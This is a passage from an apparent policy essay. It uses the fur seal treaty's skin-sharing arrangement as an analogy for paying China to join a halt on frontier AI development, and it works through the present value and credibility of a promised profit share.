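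The island owners paid the hunters in skins. The owners could kill surplus young males on land without shrinking the herd. The United States and Russia each gave 15% of their catch to Japan and 15% to Canada, and Japan, which had a small colony, gave 10% to each of the other three. The United States also advanced Japan and Canada $200,000 each at the start. If the American islands yielded 60,000 skins in a year, Japan and Canada would get 9,000 each and the United States would keep 42,000.

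The payments were credible because both sides could retaliate. The hunters could have gone back to sea if the skins had stopped coming. Cheating would have shrunk the herd that supplied the hunters' own share, and the treaty banned imports of skins taken at sea. Receiving skins also didn't teach anyone a dangerous skill. The herd recovered to well over a million, and the arrangement lasted until 1941, when Japan withdrew, complaining that the seals ate too many fish.

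The seal treaty could pay for itself because restraint produced more seals, which the parties could divide up and sell. They couldn't do that with safety, the main benefit of restraint on AI. The closest equivalent to a share of the seals would be a share of the profits from any AI developed after a halt.

Such a share could be valuable. Suppose the United States promised China $30 billion a year, forever, starting after a five-year halt. At a 3% discount rate, that promise is worth about $860 billion today. Paying China $470 billion a year during the halt has a present value of $2.2 trillion, so the promise would cover about 40% of that amount. If Chinese leaders thought there was only a one-in-four chance that the United States would keep its word, it would cover about 10%. They would have particular reason to doubt the promise if only China had stopped.

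A profit share also gives its owner a reason to want the halt to end, because the money arrives only once development resumes. The hunters' share of the skins, by contrast, shrank if anyone broke the ban. Negotiators could weaken this incentive by granting a country another part of its share for each year of verified restraint. They could also secure the share with assets the United States would find hard to take back, such as company stock held in a third country. That would make the payment more credible without giving China access to the models, but the stock would still be worth most to China if the companies soon returned to building frontier AI.
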